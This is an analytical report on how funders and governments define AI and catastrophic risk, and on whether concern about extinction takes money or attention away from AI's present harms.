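The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has an even wider remit. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gives its mission as the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which covers both preventing extinction and improving the lives of farm animals. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million of recommended grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that about 86% went to AI, 7% to biosecurity and 0.5% to all other global catastrophic risks. For 2026, SFF planned to give $20–40 million,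 including new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement.

Humanity AI, a joint project of ten American foundations including Ford and MacArthur, focuses on AI's effects on work, education, culture and security. Humanity AI (2026) describes a $500 million, five-year effort to ensure that AI "serves the public good". The project gave $8 million in its first round in May 2026 and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). The Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title lists $500,000 for the AI Now Institute to study AI's effects on labour, climate and government. A casualty threshold would make little sense here, because it would exclude harms such as an artist losing her income to AI.

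### Grants that fit under several headings

| Grant | Funder and heading | Amount | Where else it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | SFF, from evaluators in the Freedom Track | $1.56 million | Extinction risk |
| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | SFF, from evaluators in the Freedom Track | $30,000 | Global catastrophic risk from any cause |
| Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab, Cornell | SFF, from evaluators in the Fairness Track | $170,000 | Humanity AI's work on present harms |
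| Epoch AI, for data, benchmarks and the economics of AI | Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $68 million over three years | Research on jobs and the economy |

The first two rows show that a heading can mislead. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators worked in a main track, a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track. The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99 million, far above the planned $2–4 million, while the Fairness Track's recommended $1.8 million. The largest Freedom Track grant went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so these totals don't show that Tallinn put civil liberties well ahead of fighting discrimination. The fund warns that evaluators crossed the boundaries so often that the tracks mean less than they seem to.

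Different donors also pay for the same work under different names. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* records two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring scientists together to work on reducing AI risks. Packard filed the 2025 grant under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum — Operating Expenses* records $1.17 million from Open Philanthropy to what appears to be the same organisation, under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Nor do the donors divide neatly into two camps. Packard is one of Humanity AI's founders, and it has also backed an AI safety fund alongside Tallinn, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

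Coefficient Giving now calls its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI", which no longer mentions risk, and the programme's spending has grown enormously. Coefficient attributes the growth mainly to the belief that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and the expectation that new donors will soon enter the field, rather than to the programme's new name. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, says the organisation changed its own name because it was working with more donors.

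*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces the closure of a smaller fund, the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. Its successor will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. A researcher studying how to prevent a nuclear war that doesn't involve AI would have to look elsewhere for money, even though such a war could kill billions. The limit depends on the cause of a disaster, not its size. The staff chose this limit because, according to the announcement, they see fewer opportunities in biological and nuclear work and know less about it. The new name seems to follow from that choice.

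### What governments put under each name

The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of its annual defence bill. The act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that results in human extinction, which leaves out permanent tyranny and a collapse without recovery. Global catastrophic risk covers events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation on a global scale, but the act sets no numerical threshold. It also uses the term "catastrophic incident" for a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, which could include a severe regional earthquake.

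Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess global catastrophic and existential threats over the next 30 years, but the plans it required for protecting civilians concern catastrophic incidents. Combining the categories this way is reasonable, because people need food, water and electricity after an earthquake as much as after a nuclear war. But since emergency plans can't help after extinction, the government could meet the planning duty without doing much about that risk.

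RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, published the assessment in October 2024. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND's researchers concluded that the overall risk had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade. The act required reports and plans but created no grant programme, so it offers little evidence about whether a definition affects funding.

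In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the same day that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute had previously studied bias, for example in the career advice that language models gave to teenagers from richer and poorer families.

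Along with its new name, the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on present harms such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The research agenda it published in May 2025 kept loss of control, the alignment of AI systems, and effects on society, alongside chemical, biological and cyber misuse. Two months later, the institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. The change to "Security" therefore moved its focus from one kind of present harm to another and left most of its work on extreme risks in place. Ministers announced the name and the new priorities together, so both probably came from the same political decision.

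### Whether existential risk takes money from present harms

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. Blake Richards and three colleagues offered a mechanism in the magazine *Noema*: people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. That is plausible, but attention to extinction could come at the expense of algorithmic bias or of subjects unrelated to AI, and the mechanism doesn't establish which.

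Late in 2023, someone who worked in AI governance used public data to test the critics' claim that concern about extinction draws attention or money away from present harms, and posted the results on an online forum. Concern about extinction had surged that spring, so if the critics were right, interest in present harms or funding to address them should have fallen afterwards.

Attention and funding for AI's present harms mostly didn't fall as concern about existential risk grew. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and members of Congress kept introducing bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. Prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000,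 or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ten foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, but didn't say by when.

The main evidence on the other side was the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better suited to the other harms.

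The analysis also used a statistical model to estimate how searches about existential risk affected searches about other topics. The estimate for copyright was −0.3 standard deviations. For "AI ethics" it was −0.1, with a margin of error that just excluded zero. Most of the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero, and a few were positive. These results depend on the assumption that nothing except general interest in AI drove both kinds of search. The author accepted that this was unrealistic and called the evidence weak.

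The funding evidence covers only three recipients and two donors. Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, so the August 2023 awards may reflect choices made before the surge. The evidence also can't show how much the recipients would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction. Even if their income grew, it might have grown more without a rival cause.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion, with some complications. Humanity AI's $500 million is more than twice the amount promised in 2023, although the foundations may have spent some of it on similar work anyway. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, the best example of a policy that covered both kinds of risk, but he did not do so to focus on extinction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, has since said that he was wrong about the distraction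 argument. He thinks the AI safety and AI ethics movements have often benefited from each other's policy efforts, even though they generally avoid working together.

Coefficient's other giving has grown alongside its AI giving. Berger reports that total giving rose by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, an increase of at least $330 million. AI and biosecurity account for $218 million of that increase, so the rest must have grown too. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, in 2026 Coefficient also raised its planned support for the charities recommended by GiveWell, which mostly work on health in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion. If Moskovitz and Tuna had never worried about AI, the money now spent on it might have gone to malaria nets or animal welfare rather than to research on biased algorithms.

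The critics have a stronger case about present harms' share of AI philanthropy. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026 alone. The amounts listed by donor in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, with some double counting. Funding for present harms could therefore grow every year and still be a shrinking share of the total. Whether that counts as crowding out depends on whether one thinks the two causes are entitled to the same funds.

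Competition for people may matter more than competition for money. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it encourages the groups it funds to pay higher salaries to attract talent. A university lab studying discrimination could keep all its grants and still lose its best researchers to an AI safety organisation, and none of the indicators in the forum analysis would have detected that loss.

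Some people who worry about extinction make the reverse complaint, that concern about present harms takes talent and money from alignment research, but they have no better data than the other side. The signs that AI is displacing other global catastrophic risks in funding are clearer. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* suggests that SFF used to spend a larger share of its money on nuclear war and general resilience to disasters, though it is based on a less close analysis of the earlier years. But the pattern isn't uniform, since Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew about fivefold in under two years.

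### The missing data

No study has isolated the effect of definitions on funding. Public databases record labels, budgets and stated criteria, but not rejected proposals or what a grant officer thought "catastrophic" meant when comparing proposals.

SFF probably has the most useful records. Evaluators from all three tracks can consider every eligible application in its main round, and each evaluator specifies how valuable it would be to give an applicant more money. In 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI got $318,000 from the Fairness Track, $7,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Main Track. That difference can't be attributed to the headings, because SFF chose different people for each track, and the published sums also depend on how much Tallinn trusted each evaluator. To test whether the headings matter, SFF could assign evaluators to them at random, give everyone the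 same applications and compare their original scores. One round with twelve evaluators would be too small for a reliable answer, so SFF would have to repeat the exercise or recruit more evaluators.

Researchers could read several years of accepted and rejected proposals to a donor as large as Coefficient, with the headings removed, and classify each by the smallest disaster it would help to prevent. If the mix of accepted proposals changed soon after a programme got a new name or definition, while the mix of submissions stayed the same, the wording would be a plausible cause. Researchers would still have to rule out the new staff, donors and beliefs about AI that Coefficient acquired at about the same time as its new name. It would be simpler to ask donors what they thought they were funding.
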